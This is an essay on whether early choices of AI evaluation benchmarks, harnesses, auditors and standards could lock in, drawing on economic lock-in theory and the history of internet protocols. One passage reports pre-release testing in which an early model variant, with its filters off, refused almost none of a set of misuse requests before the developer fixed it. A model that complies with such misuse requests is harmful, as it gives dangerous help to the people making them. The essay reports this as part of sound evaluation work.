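# Path dependence in early choices of AI evaluation infrastructure and standards

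## What AI evaluation is built from, and what could become fixed

AI evaluation is the testing of AI systems to find out what they can do and what harm they could cause. Developers use the results when deciding whether to release a model, customers use them to choose between products, and governments have begun to base policy on them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) lists what this work needs: computing power, access to the models, test sets, testing tools, and the funding and agreements that keep these available. Together, these form evaluation infrastructure.

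Most of this infrastructure is only a few years old. Economists call a process path-dependent when its outcome depends on the order of earlier events. They call it lock-in when users stay with a choice because any one of them would lose more than they gained by leaving. If AI evaluation works this way, tests and audit habits adopted in a hurry could outlast their usefulness, and more openness at the start might prevent that.

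### From a model to a safety claim

On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released its model GPT-6.2 Astra and published the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which describes the model's tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity and "High" both for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement, as EconoTimes reported in *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). These ratings are levels of dangerous capability on the company's own scale, and they depend on a good deal of evaluation infrastructure.

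AI evaluation is built on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules that people use to compare AI models. SecureBio, an outside group that studies biological risks, ran several on the AI model Astra before its release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives a score of about 61% on a virology test where human experts average 21.6%.

A harness is the software that feeds tasks to a model, collects its answers and computes the score. Choices in its design affect that score. For example, SecureBio's 61% excludes any questions the model refused to answer. If the model refused any, a harness that counted refusals as errors would report a lower score.

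SecureBio is a third-party evaluator, meaning a person or organisation that tests an AI system and is neither its developer nor a customer. It received access on 26 October, sent preliminary findings on 30 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. Its testing changed the product. With the external filters switched off, an early variant refused only 2.1% of the requests in one misuse benchmark, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused them all. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused every request. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which Britain's AI Security Institute published two weeks after the release, reports that the model solved a test on a mock corporate network with no deliberately planted way in.

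In an audit, an outside party examines something against stated criteria and reports an opinion. SecureBio's assessment does not fully meet this definition. It reports measurements and weaknesses, and SecureBio reviewed its own work against a standard, AEF-1, that sets conditions for the evaluator (enough access, time and freedom of method) rather than a pass mark for the model.

Certification is a formal statement that a product or organisation meets a named standard. In accreditation, a higher body approves the auditors or certifiers themselves. In *Schellman CEO*, Avani Desai (2026) recommends accreditation as a check on an assessor's competence and impartiality. Desai heads the audit firm Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance.

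The last component is law. California's frontier AI act, SB 53, leaves companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while public bodies verify their claims. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this as generating evidence for later policy.

| Layer | Usual supplier | Open or proprietary | Rough life before replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
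| Benchmark | Universities, developers, specialist evaluators | Mostly open; sensitive safety tests often private | Months to a few years as a useful measure, longer in habitual use |
| Harness | Open-source projects; developers' and evaluators' in-house teams | Both | Years, since people add new benchmarks to old software |
| Evaluator | Nonprofits, firms, government institutes | Access usually by private agreement | Weeks per engagement; years for the organisation |
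| Audit report | Audit and assurance firms | Usually the client's to share | Until the next model or the next audit period |
| Certificate | Certification firms | Public certificate, private evidence | One to three years, with checks in between |
| Accreditation | National accreditation bodies | Public criteria, private files | Up to about five years |
| Formal standard | International and national standards bodies | Text often for sale | Review about every five years |
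| Law | Legislatures | Open text | Years, until amendment |

AI practice is too new to show how long certificates, accreditations and formal standards last, so the table uses their usual lifetimes in other fields. Some AI schemes plan to move faster. For example, AIUC-1, a private certification for AI agents, includes quarterly retesting.

There is more evidence about benchmarks. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) examined how many of 60 text benchmarks in current use had saturated, meaning that they no longer separate the best models from one another. Its saturation index is exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index approaches 1 as the gap closes. At the paper's threshold of 0.7, or a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, 29 of the 60 had saturated. The share was 42.9% among benchmarks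 less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, but the trend was not statistically significant.

The count of 29 depends on how the noise is estimated. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, Akhtar and colleagues estimated it as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions. Using the full number would lower the index across all benchmarks. Their ranking would hardly change, but only 18.3% would stay in the same saturation band out of the five.

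It is unsettled whether benchmarks are becoming uninformative faster than they used to. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) says this now takes months, compared with years for the image tests of early deep learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) treats the speedup as an open question that only dated score histories and a definition of usefulness fixed in advance could settle. People may also keep using a benchmark after it stops being informative. The oldest benchmark in Akhtar and colleagues' sample was nine and a half years old and still in use.

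### Formal and de facto standards

A formal standard is a document that a recognised standards body has agreed through a set procedure. Abdu and Jacobs (2026), in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, stress that such a document is technical and rests on consensus, which draws its authority from experts in the field and often from the body that approves it. Bodies differ in what they accept as consensus. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has strict voting procedures and rules for balancing the interests represented, while the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical rules for the internet, requires only "rough consensus". Since around the 1980s, small consortia of firms have offered a quicker route to standards by leaving out most other interested parties.

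A de facto standard is a practice that most people follow because others do, although no official body has adopted it. Many popular benchmarks are de facto standards. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how they become standards: people use a benchmark to sort safe models from unsafe ones, laboratories compete for the top score, and the benchmark's flaws carry over into what the public believes about AI. Abdu and Jacobs point out that in other technical fields, a committee usually agrees on a standard before evaluators test against it, whereas in AI the tests came first and policymakers often treat them as if they were agreed standards.

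AEF-1 is an in-between case. Third-party evaluators proposed it themselves, and it will shape practice only if enough evaluators and developers choose to follow it.

### Four senses of openness

People who ask for open evaluation can mean different things. A test or standard has open text if anyone can read it, and open use if anyone can implement it for free. It has open participation if anyone can help decide what goes into it, and open results if anyone can inspect what it produced.

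OpenAI has publicly described how its Bio-Probe test works, but the test set is private. According to the description quoted in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026), the model receives a hypothesis and the context of an experiment, and estimates the probability that the experiment supports the hypothesis. The test set consists of 21 experimental results that seven academics have not yet made public. There is a good reason to keep them private, since a model is unlikely to have memorised unpublished results, but outsiders cannot rerun the test or check a score and have to trust what OpenAI reports.

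### The worry, in five premises

The case for acting early on openness rests on five claims:

1. Developers, evaluators and governments are making lasting choices now.
2. Adoption reinforces itself.
3. Some of what people are adopting is poor practice.
4. Correcting it later is costly.
5. Openness early on lowers the risk.

The argument depends on all of them. If tests stop being useful and people replace them every two years, bad tests disappear without any intervention. Lock-in also does little harm if current practice is good.

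Some of the choices being made now may last. Six companies have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. In California, Singer and colleagues expect the first decisions under SB 53 to shape the state's handling of AI risk for years. State officials are deciding which companies the law covers, how detailed a company's safety framework must be and how to sort incident reports. New York and Illinois have already passed similar laws, so they could copy a weak choice by California. Benchmarks, however, keep being replaced, which suggests that a rule or an institution is more likely to become fixed than a particular test.

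A test's influence could plausibly reinforce itself. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) describe how investors put money into high scorers, developers train for the tests that attract money, and the press reports the rankings, all of which makes the same tests matter more in the next round. Tests also have a network effect, because a score is more useful when competitors have published theirs on the same test.

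The data are consistent with this picture but don't prove it. In *Emergent evaluation hubs in a decentralizing large language model ecosystem*, Cebrian, Kito and Castro Fernandez (2025) scored institutions by the citations and software popularity of their benchmarks. They found a Gini coefficient of 0.89, where 0 is perfect equality and 1 means a single holder has everything. They used a language model to identify where each benchmark's creators worked, which adds some error. The field could also be this concentrated because a few groups simply built better tests.

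"Poor practice" here covers three faults: scores that do not measure what they are meant to measure, auditors who depend on those they audit, and results that no outsider can check. All three are easy to find. Akhtar and colleagues recorded known quality problems in 40 of their 60 benchmarks, including wrong answer keys and test questions that had leaked into training data. The flawed benchmarks were on average about 21 months older than the rest, so the figure may partly reflect how long critics had to examine them. A test without errors can also mislead. Abdu and Jacobs recall that GPT-4 made headlines by passing the bar exam, though passing the exam is different from practising law.

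Evaluators' dependence on developers is harder to measure, and it starts with access, which developers can grant or withhold. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the companies gave METR, a group that tests the most capable models, access to internal systems and confidential information. They then approved which non-public information it could disclose. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed going further by placing evaluators inside AI companies. The legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the idea "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" when Krywko asked her about it for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (2026). Under Amodei's proposal, Anthropic could redact proprietary or security-sensitive material but could not suppress a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Outsiders would have trouble telling whether the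 company had followed that rule, so this arrangement also has the problem of unverifiable results.

The claim about cost has the weakest support so far. *EvalSafetyGap* lists what replacing a benchmark requires (assembling new questions, winning adoption and standardising the procedure) but does not estimate the costs. *Scaling, Lock-In, and Proxy Compliance* (2026) makes a more general argument, though about customers of AI providers rather than users of tests. In its formal model, even moderate switching costs do damage because they weaken customers' threat to leave, a threat that helps keep providers honest. Whether the same holds for a company tied to an auditor or a certificate is an empirical question.

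The kind of openness matters, because an invitation to take part in an evaluation may not bring any say over the outcome. Adan and colleagues looked at a 2025 joint exercise of national AI safety institutes in which Kenyan researchers built new tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and there is no record of Kenya running a model. Across the twelve African evaluation projects in the study, teams that designed a test without controlling the computing power, funding or model access behind it never achieved more than partial independence. The sample is small, and Adan and colleagues chose the projects for what the records could show.

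### The opposite worry

Many people who work on AI assurance fear instead that the field will standardize too little. Without a common standard, nobody can compare results, and a weak assessment can pass for a strong one. In *Standardize Evaluations As Appropriate* (2024), the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration called standards development critical for evaluations that others can replicate and compare, but conceded that the methods themselves needed more research.

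Desai points out that the White House agreement does not define who may assess a company or what independence requires. Two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour, and a customer reading the reports might not notice. Schellman, which sells assessments, would profit from stricter rules on who qualifies, but the gap Desai describes is real. Krywko found in September 2026 that there was still no standard for a rigorous AI audit. Abdu and Jacobs, who do not sell assessments, see the same weakness in benchmarks. There are so many, and so little agreement on which suits which purpose, that a company can pick the ones that make it look good.

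Delaying a common standard also harms people. Singer and colleagues say lawmakers face an evidence dilemma, in which acting too soon risks entrenching ineffective policy and waiting leaves the public exposed. But a common standard need not be permanent. How hard it would be to change depends on who owns it, how many others have built on it, and whether users can carry their old results over to a replacement.

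## What economic theory says about lock-in

Since the 1980s, economists have tried to explain why people keep using standards that few of them would choose if they were starting over. Much of the debate has been about the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, David (1985) claimed that chance events in the nineteenth century left typists with an inferior layout, and that three features of the typing business then kept them using it.

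### QWERTY and David's three conditions

Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, moved the keys of his typewriter out of alphabetical order because its typebars jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Remington took over manufacture in 1873 and finished the QWERTY layout. QWERTY had no commanding lead at first. David estimates that the United States had little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines at the start of the 1880s, and rivals were soon selling typewriters with no typebars to jam. Some used the Ideal keyboard, whose home row held ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. Even so, between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began offering QWERTY as an option.

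In David's account, touch typing led to QWERTY's lock-in. It appeared in the late 1880s and was taught from the start on Remington's QWERTY layout. The machine and the skill were useful only together, which David calls technical interrelatedness. There were also returns to common use, because employers gained from having more QWERTY typists to hire, and typists gained from having more offices with QWERTY machines. Finally, the investment in training was hard to reverse. Retraining a typist was expensive, while changing a machine's keys became cheaper and cheaper, so manufacturers adapted their machines to the typists.

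AI evaluation plausibly meets all three conditions to some degree. A benchmark needs a harness that can run it, shared tests become more useful as more people use them, and a developer that changes its harness may have to rerun old models to keep its records comparable. The strength of these effects is an empirical question.

David's evidence that QWERTY is a bad keyboard has not held up well. He cited US Navy experiments in which retraining typists on the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1932, paid for itself within ten days. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) re-examined the original studies. Lewin, who is sympathetic to Liebowitz and Margolis, describes their findings in *The Market Process and the Economics of QWERTY* (2001). The Navy report left out part of its QWERTY sample, and August Dvorak, who owned the patent, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies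 and may have helped run the tests. Dvorak's own comparisons had no control groups. A more careful government study by Earle Strong in 1956 found that retraining on Dvorak would never repay its cost.

Estimates of Dvorak's advantage over QWERTY today are modest. The economic historian Douglas Puffert reports that Liebowitz and Margolis put it at 2–6% at most, while the ergonomics expert Donald Norman puts it at about 10%. *Lock-in, path dependence, and the internationalization of QWERTY* (Kay, 2013) concludes that QWERTY and its national variants were highly efficient adaptations to their users' needs.

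QWERTY may well have won because of early events, even if its rivals were hardly any better. Puffert points out that Liebowitz and Margolis never answered David's argument about independent typing teachers. They suggested that rival manufacturers could have trained typists themselves, but gave no evidence that any did so in the years that mattered.

### Arthur's model

The economist W. Brian Arthur worked out mathematically how early chance can decide a contest between technologies. He set out the first version of his model in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) and published its standard form in 1989.

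Two technologies, A and B, compete for users. Nobody owns either of them. Users arrive one at a time, choose the technology that is worth more to them at that moment, and keep it. There are two types of user: R-users naturally prefer A and S-users naturally prefer B. Both types also value a technology more if more people have already adopted it. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of earlier adopters, the payoffs are:

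| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B | Natural preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-user | a_R + r·n_A | b_R + r·n_B | A, since a_R > b_R |
| S-user | a_S + s·n_A | b_S + s·n_B | B, since b_S > a_S |

The numbers r and s measure how much each earlier adoption adds. When they are positive, economists speak of increasing returns.

An S-user abandons B when a_S + s·n_A is greater than b_S + s·n_B. Rearranging gives

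n_A − n_B > (b_S − a_S)/s.

R-users liked A from the start and like it even more now that it is ahead, so past this point everyone chooses A. Each choice adds to A's lead, and the market never comes back. By the same reasoning, R-users abandon A, and everyone chooses B, once

n_B − n_A > (a_R − b_R)/r.

Between these two barriers, R-users take A and S-users take B, so A's lead goes up or down by one depending on who arrives next. If the two types are equally common, the lead behaves like a gambler's winnings on fair coin tosses and is certain to hit one of the barriers eventually. Which barrier it hits depends on what Arthur calls small events, such as whose old machine wears out first.

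With constant or diminishing returns, these accidents average out, and each technology eventually gets half the market. With increasing returns, even an observer who knows every user's preferences cannot predict which technology will win, and the winner may not be the better one. Small subsidies also stop having any effect once adoption has passed a barrier.

### A worked example with two harnesses

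Suppose AI developers choose between harness A and harness B, with numbers invented for illustration. Half are R-users, for whom A has a natural advantage worth 15 units, and half are S-users, for whom B has a natural advantage worth 5. Each earlier adoption of a harness adds one unit to its value for everyone (r = s = 1), and an indifferent developer chooses the leader. The barriers, measured as A's adoptions minus B's, are then at +5, where S-users start choosing A, and at −15, where R-users start choosing B.

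Because the coin is fair, the average lead stays at zero. If p is the probability that A wins, then 5p − 15(1 − p) = 0, so p = 15/20, or 75%. A is more likely to win because its supporters are harder to persuade.

The average time to lock-in follows from another property of coin tosses, which is that the average squared lead grows by one with every toss. At lock-in, the squared lead is 25 with probability 75% and 225 with probability 25%. This averages 75, so the market locks in after 75 adoptions on average.

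The order of arrival can determine which option developers adopt. Suppose a group of 20 developers has 5 R-users and 15 S-users. If the R-users arrive first, A's lead reaches 5 and the S-users adopt A too, but if the S-users arrive first, all 20 adopt B. The result also gets harder to reverse over time. Once A is 105 ahead, a new S-user would want 100 units of compensation to choose B.

Neither harness in this example is better overall, since different developers prefer different ones. Arthur used another set of payoffs to show how a market can end up with an inferior technology. Everyone has the same preferences, and the first adopter gets 10 from A or 4 from B. A's payoff rises by 1 for every ten adoptions of A, and B's rises by 3 for every ten adoptions of B. After 90 adoptions, A's payoff is 19, whereas B's would have been 31 if everyone had chosen B. But the first adopter chooses A,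 which makes A more attractive to the next, and nobody ever adopts B.

### What a converter changes

A converter is a tool or shared format that lets users of rival systems exchange results. Arthur notes that barriers also appear when the value of one technology depends on how many people use the other, so his model can accommodate a converter.

Suppose a converter lets users of each harness get 80% of the benefit of every adoption of the other. An R-user's payoff from A becomes a_R + r(n_A + 0.8·n_B), and the other payoffs change in the same way. Only 20% of any lead now counts as an advantage, so a lead must be five times as large to change anyone's choice. The barriers move from +5 and −15 to +25 and −75. A's chance of winning is still 75%, because 75/100 equals 15/20, but the expected time to lock-in rises from 5 × 15 = 75 adoptions to 25 × 75 = 1,875.

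| Benefit shared through the converter | Barriers | Chance that A wins | Average adoptions before lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +5 and −15 | 75% | 75 |
| 50% | +10 and −30 | 75% | 300 |
| 80% | +25 and −75 | 75% | 1,875 |
| 90% | +50 and −150 | 75% | 7,500 |
| 100% | None | Neither locks in | Never |

In general, a converter that shares a fraction c of the benefit multiplies the waiting time by 1/(1 − c)², so a good converter lengthens the wait much more than a poor one.

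The odds stay the same only because the two types are equally common. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns* includes the formula for unequal groups. If 45% of the developers are R-users and 55% are S-users, A wins about 36% of the time without the converter and 0.7% of the time with it. Over a long contest, luck matters less and the larger group nearly always wins. This can be worse for developers as a whole. In this example, the smaller group cares three times as much about its choice, so developers would be better off overall if A won.

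Converters can also make it cheaper to leave an old system. When direct current competed with alternating current in the early electricity industry, Thomas Edison, who backed direct current, had not expected anyone to invent an economical converter between the two (David 2000, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*). David and Julie Bunn studied this episode in 1988 and called such devices gateway technologies. With a converter, a utility could join an alternating-current network without scrapping its direct-current equipment, which eased the move to alternating current, the eventual winner.

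A shared format for AI test results could work in the same way if it let evaluators carry their old scores over to a new harness. The slow spread of IPv6, a newer internet protocol that is not directly compatible with the old one, shows how hard switching can be without a simple converter. But users may become tied to the converter itself. If a common format leaves out something important, such as how often a model refused to answer, everyone who relies on the format will lack that information.

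### When lock-in is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis accept that the past shapes what people use today. What they dispute is that markets often get stuck with errors that somebody could have corrected. Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, distinguish three degrees of path dependence:

- **First degree:** an early choice lasts, but does no harm. Two answer formats might work equally well, with one surviving because an early benchmark used it.
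- **Second degree:** the choice turns out badly, but nobody could have known at the time. Evaluators might build their work around a benchmark before anyone discovers that its questions are easy to memorise.
- **Third degree:** the choice is bad and avoidable. People knew of a better option whose benefits exceeded all the costs of reaching it, including the cost of organising the move, and still did not take it.

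The AI examples are hypothetical. Liebowitz and Margolis consider only third-degree path dependence a market failure, and they think it is rare because it requires an odd distribution of knowledge. In Arthur's example of technology A winning over the better technology B, somebody must know that B will be better once enough people use it, because otherwise the error was unforeseeable. The other users must know so little that they consider only their own immediate payoff. The person who knows must also fail to profit from that knowledge. B's owner could subsidise the first users and recover the money from later ones, and could afford to outbid A's owner because B creates more value in the end.

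The history of video recorders gives some support to the view that a head start does not protect a product from a rival that people prefer. Sony put its Betamax recorder on sale in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. The rival VHS format arrived in the summer of 1977 with four hours of recording time and was outselling Betamax within months. Puffert adds that positive feedback also mattered, because manufacturers and shops backed VHS partly because they saw others doing so.

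The remedy in their argument depends on an owner who can afford early losses because profits will follow. A harness or benchmark that anyone may use for free often has no such owner, which is the "unsponsored" case that Arthur modelled. Free use makes a tool easier to adopt and adapt, but a better free tool may still need a foundation or a government to pay for its early growth.

In his 2000 reply, David objected that the three degrees classify outcomes by their efficiency and reveal little about the process that produced them. He and Arthur use "lock-in" to mean that a system has entered a stable state, good or bad, that it will not leave without an outside shock. He also argued that Liebowitz and Margolis had defined serious lock-in so narrowly that rational people could hardly ever be in it, because people will move if everyone knows that moving would leave them better off after all switching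 costs.

David's more important objection is that a switch may be too expensive today only because of an avoidable decision years ago. By Liebowitz and Margolis's standard, a test that stays in use because replacing it would cost more than the benefit is efficient, even if a little more care at the start might have avoided the whole expense. I find this a persuasive reason to examine early decisions, though it requires judging what people could reasonably have known.

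David recommended that governments keep options open longer than impatient buyers would like, and pay for better information before a commitment becomes hard to reverse. He did not conclude that governments should choose the winning technology. He acknowledged that waiting delays the benefits of a common standard. How long to wait depends on how fast useful information arrives.

### Why people wait for each other

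Even when everyone would gain from a switch, each user may wait for someone else to go first. Suppose, again only for illustration, two laboratories use an old harness that is worth 10 units to each of them. A new one would be worth 12 to each if both moved. A laboratory that moved alone would get only 6, and the one it left behind would get 7. If a laboratory believes the other will move with probability p, it expects 12p + 6(1 − p) from moving and 7p + 10(1 − p) from staying, so it should move only if p is above 4/9, or about 44%. Two laboratories that would both prefer to switch together may therefore keep the old harness because each thinks the other is too unlikely to move.

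Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner developed the theory of such delays in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985). They showed that full information can remove the problem. If firms decide in turn and all know that everyone prefers the new technology, the last firm will switch once the others have. The firm before it can count on that, and so on back to the first, which can safely lead. But when firms are unsure how much the others want to change, several may be willing to follow while none is willing to lead, which they called excess inertia.

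Firms that want the same thing benefit from discussing their intentions. But Farrell and Saloner found that such discussion can increase inertia when the firms' preferences conflict. Open participation in a standards discussion might therefore speed up a change that everybody wants and slow down one that divides the participants.

In a second paper in 1986, Farrell and Saloner considered an installed base, meaning the people who already use the old technology. The first users of a new technology have few others to exchange results with, and they bear this disadvantage for the benefit of those who come later. People may therefore switch to a better technology too late or not at all. They may also switch too soon, when newcomers rush to a new technology and strand the existing users, who can lose more than the newcomers gain. Announcing a product early can change which technology prevails,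 because people who would have joined the old system wait for the new one.

### Why institutions can be harder to change

Laws, professions and regulators often last longer than products. David (1994), in *Why Are Institutions the ‘Carriers of History’?*, offered three reasons. First, people coordinate by expecting each other to act as they did before, so a precedent can last even if it began by chance. Second, like durable equipment, an organisation's ways of gathering and passing on information take time to build and are of little use elsewhere. Third, an organisation's rules have to fit together, so it is hard to change one alone. David's example is the US Federal Reserve, which still has 12 regional banks because of the interests that shaped the 1913 legislation.

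The political scientist Paul Pierson extended the argument to politics in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics* (2000). Citizens who dislike a law cannot switch to another the way customers can often switch products, and changing the law takes collective action. Those who gain from a rule can use the power it gives them to strengthen it. The results of policy are also hard to observe, so errors are less obvious than defects in a product, and there may be no competitor to expose them. Politicians often have short time horizons, which discourages them from accepting immediate losses for improvements that arrive after the next election. People who design institutions also frequently make them deliberately hard to change, to bind their successors or to give others enough certainty to invest.

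If Pierson is right, an AI benchmark should be easier to replace than a legal duty to hire a particular kind of auditor. The auditors would have both a reason to lobby for keeping the duty and the means to do so, and dissatisfied clients could not stop buying audits. Competition between institutions can weaken this lock-in, for example when several states try different laws.

Regulations seem to have kept an old technology in use on British railways. Until the mid-twentieth century, the railways carried coal in small, antiquated wagons, many of which belonged to collieries. According to Peter Scott's research, summarised by Puffert, modern wagons owned by the railways would have cut operating costs by about 56% and earned a return to society of about 24%. But earlier regulations required the railways to carry the old wagons or compensate their owners, and much of the saving would have come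 only after most of the old wagons were gone. The small wagons disappeared after the government nationalised the railways and the coal industry.

This may be a real example of third-degree path dependence, as Puffert suggests. That depends on whether the savings would have justified the cost of changing the ownership rules earlier, which Scott did not calculate.

### Matching a model to a real case

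*An Essay on The Existence and Causes of Path Dependence* (Page, 2005) shows that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for path dependence. The fact that a popular tool becomes more useful as more people adopt it therefore does not prove that history locked it in.

Increasing returns do not always make the order of adoption matter. In Arthur's example of identical users, everyone prefers A at the outset and each adoption makes A more attractive, so A wins whatever order people arrive in. Early choices can also have lasting effects without increasing returns, and Page points to constraints as one cause. An institute with money for only one secure testing facility may be unable to build a different one later because the first used up the budget, even if nobody benefits from others' using the same design.

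Page also distinguishes effects on the next outcome from effects on the long run. In one example, an urn holds one maroon and one brown ball, and someone repeatedly draws a ball, returns it and adds another of the opposite colour. Each draw changes the odds of the next one, but the urn always tends towards an equal mix. If the person adds a ball of the same colour instead, early draws affect the final mix, which can settle at any proportion. A benchmark's influence on next year's choices is therefore weak evidence that it will still matter in ten years.

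A general theorem supports this caution. If a process has a finite number of possible states, fixed rules for moving between them, and some route from every state to every other, its long-run pattern does not depend on where it started. Anyone who claims that an early choice has permanent effects has to explain which of these conditions fails. But the influence of an early choice can take a very long time to fade, and a bad test could do a good deal of damage in the meantime.

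Claims of path dependence are hard to test because history happens only once. In *The Missing Link Between the Theory and Empirics of Path Dependence*, Vergne and Durand (2010) argue that the literature doesn't make clear why path dependence arises in some cases and not others, or how researchers can support a claim that it has. They recommend relying less on historical case studies and more on simulations, experiments and counterfactuals, which examine what would have happened otherwise. An experimenter could, for instance, offer several separate groups the same evaluation harnesses, make a different harness the early leader in each group, and see whether the groups stayed with them. This would isolate the mechanism, although participants would have far less at stake than a company with years of old results.

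Arthur's model of lock-in rests on assumptions that may not hold for AI evaluation. Its users choose once and cannot wait or plan ahead, whereas a developer can run the same AI model through two harnesses, and a large laboratory can both wait and plan. Arthur also assumes that the benefits of adoption keep growing. He notes that rival technologies can share a market if those benefits level off, which might happen once a harness has enough users to keep it well maintained. Finding out whether a real harness is close to lock-in would require measuring how many people use more than one harness, how much benefit each extra user adds, and how difficult it is to switch.

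## The history of internet protocols

A protocol is a set of rules that computers follow when they exchange data. Protocols have strong network effects, because computers that follow different rules can communicate only through a converter. In the 1980s, two families of protocols competed to link the world's computers. Governments, telephone companies and large computer makers backed Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a set of formal standards. Researchers funded by the US Defense Department developed the other family, TCP/IP, which the internet now uses.

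Accounts of why TCP/IP prevailed over OSI draw opposite lessons about openness. Thaler and Aboba (2008), in *What Makes for a Successful Protocol?*, reviewed eight cases for the Internet Architecture Board, a committee that advises on internet standards. They concluded that IPv4, the part of TCP/IP that addresses and delivers data, "succeeded because of its openness". The historian Russell (2013), in *The Internet That Wasn't*, blamed OSI's failure on its commitment to openness. Thaler and Aboba were referring to TCP/IP's free specifications and code, while Russell was referring to OSI's policy of giving every interested party a say in the design.

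### How TCP/IP prevailed

Both families grew out of an international group of researchers that formed in 1972. It wanted to link packet-switching networks, which split messages into blocks and send each block separately. In 1975 the group submitted a design to the telephone industry's standards committee, which rejected it as too risky and untested. The group's chairman, Vint Cerf, resigned and joined ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, where he and Bob Kahn directed a small community of contractors working on TCP/IP.

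Many of the others turned to ISO, which set up its OSI committee in 1977. The British, who had proposed it, wanted standards that would let new firms compete with IBM and the telephone monopolies. Any interested party could take part, and each standard had to pass through four stages of drafting, a process Russell describes as slow. Computer scientists wanted each block of data to travel independently, while telephone engineers wanted a fixed connection for each exchange, as in a phone call. Neither side gave way, so the committee included options for both, which made OSI larger and more complex. John Day, a member of the US delegation, recalled that IBM's representatives skilfully exploited the other delegates' quarrels. This fits Farrell and Saloner's finding that discussion can increase inertia when the participants want different things.

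OSI nevertheless had strong official support. In 1985 the US National Research Council recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department agreed. In 1988 the Commerce Department ordered federal agencies to buy only OSI-compliant computers after August 1990. OSI also had little competition for business customers, because the managers of the internet's subsidised backbone barred commercial traffic until 1992. But the OSI standards came slowly. In 1991 the French networking expert Louis Pouzin observed that governments still recommended OSI, although it was quicker to connect different systems with TCP products. The Commerce Department dropped its requirement in 1995 and let agencies buy TCP/IP products.

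Meanwhile, the Defense Department had made TCP/IP cheap to adopt by paying researchers in the early 1980s to build the protocols into popular operating systems, including the University of California, Berkeley's version of Unix. It also forced its contractors to switch. On 1 January 1983, ARPA stopped supporting the old protocol on its network, the ARPANET, so anyone who wanted to stay connected had to use TCP/IP.

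Engineers published the internet's specifications in a free series called Requests for Comments (RFCs), while ISO sold its standards on paper, one copy at a time. Marc Levilion, an engineer at IBM France, told Russell that a company's computing director could either load something free or pay for something more complete and elaborate. Many directors chose the free option.

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which has maintained the protocols since 1986, also works differently from ISO. Anyone can join its mailing lists, and it holds no formal votes. It promotes a specification to its highest rank only after at least two independently written implementations have worked together. According to *Ken Olsen's impact on the Internet* (Fidelman, 2011), most other standards bodies write a standard in committee, issue it and fix it in later revisions.

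### The 1992 dispute over who decides

By 1992 it was clear that IPv4 would eventually run out of addresses. The Internet Activities Board, a small group of senior engineers, recommended considering a replacement based on CLNP, an OSI protocol. In Russell's account, hundreds of engineers at an IETF meeting that July protested loudly and ousted their leaders, partly because of a prejudice against anything from OSI.

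Dave Crocker, who was on the IETF's steering group at the time, disputes this. In a reply to Russell's article (Crocker, 2013, in *OSI*), he wrote that CLNP had a reasonable chance of winning the evaluation. The board chose it before the evaluation had finished, which brought a long quarrel over the board's authority to a head. If Crocker is right, the engineers objected more to how the board made its choice than to CLNP itself.

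David Clark, one of the internet's senior designers, gave the IETF its motto at the same meeting: "We reject: kings, presidents and voting. We believe in: rough consensus and running code." *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s* (Russell, 2014) reproduces his slides, in which he also noted that an open process lets everyone be heard while a closed one makes progress. By then, TCP/IP had been the ARPANET's protocol for nine years, so ordinary engineers won this argument over authority long after a small circle had made the basic design choices.

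### Openness, money and timing

Of the four senses of openness, OSI was strong on participation but weak on text, because its standards cost money. TCP/IP had open text and open use from early on, but participation was narrow. *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (Crocker, 2026) quotes a message in which Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's book as arguing that TCP/IP's designers had only one customer to satisfy, the Defense Department. TCP/IP also had something close to open results, because anyone with the Berkeley code could run it and see whether it worked.

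Thaler and Aboba rated each of their cases on several kinds of openness, including free code, which is separate from the right to implement a specification. Six of the protocols show how loosely openness and success go together:

| Protocol | Open text | Open use | Free code | Open participation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPv4 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Succeeded |
| IPX, a rival to IPv4 | No | No | No | No | Lost to IPv4 |
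| HTTP and HTML, for web pages | Yes | At first, for academic use | Partly | Not at first | Succeeded |
| WEP, for Wi-Fi encryption | Partly | Partly | Essentially no | Yes | Succeeded despite its flaws |
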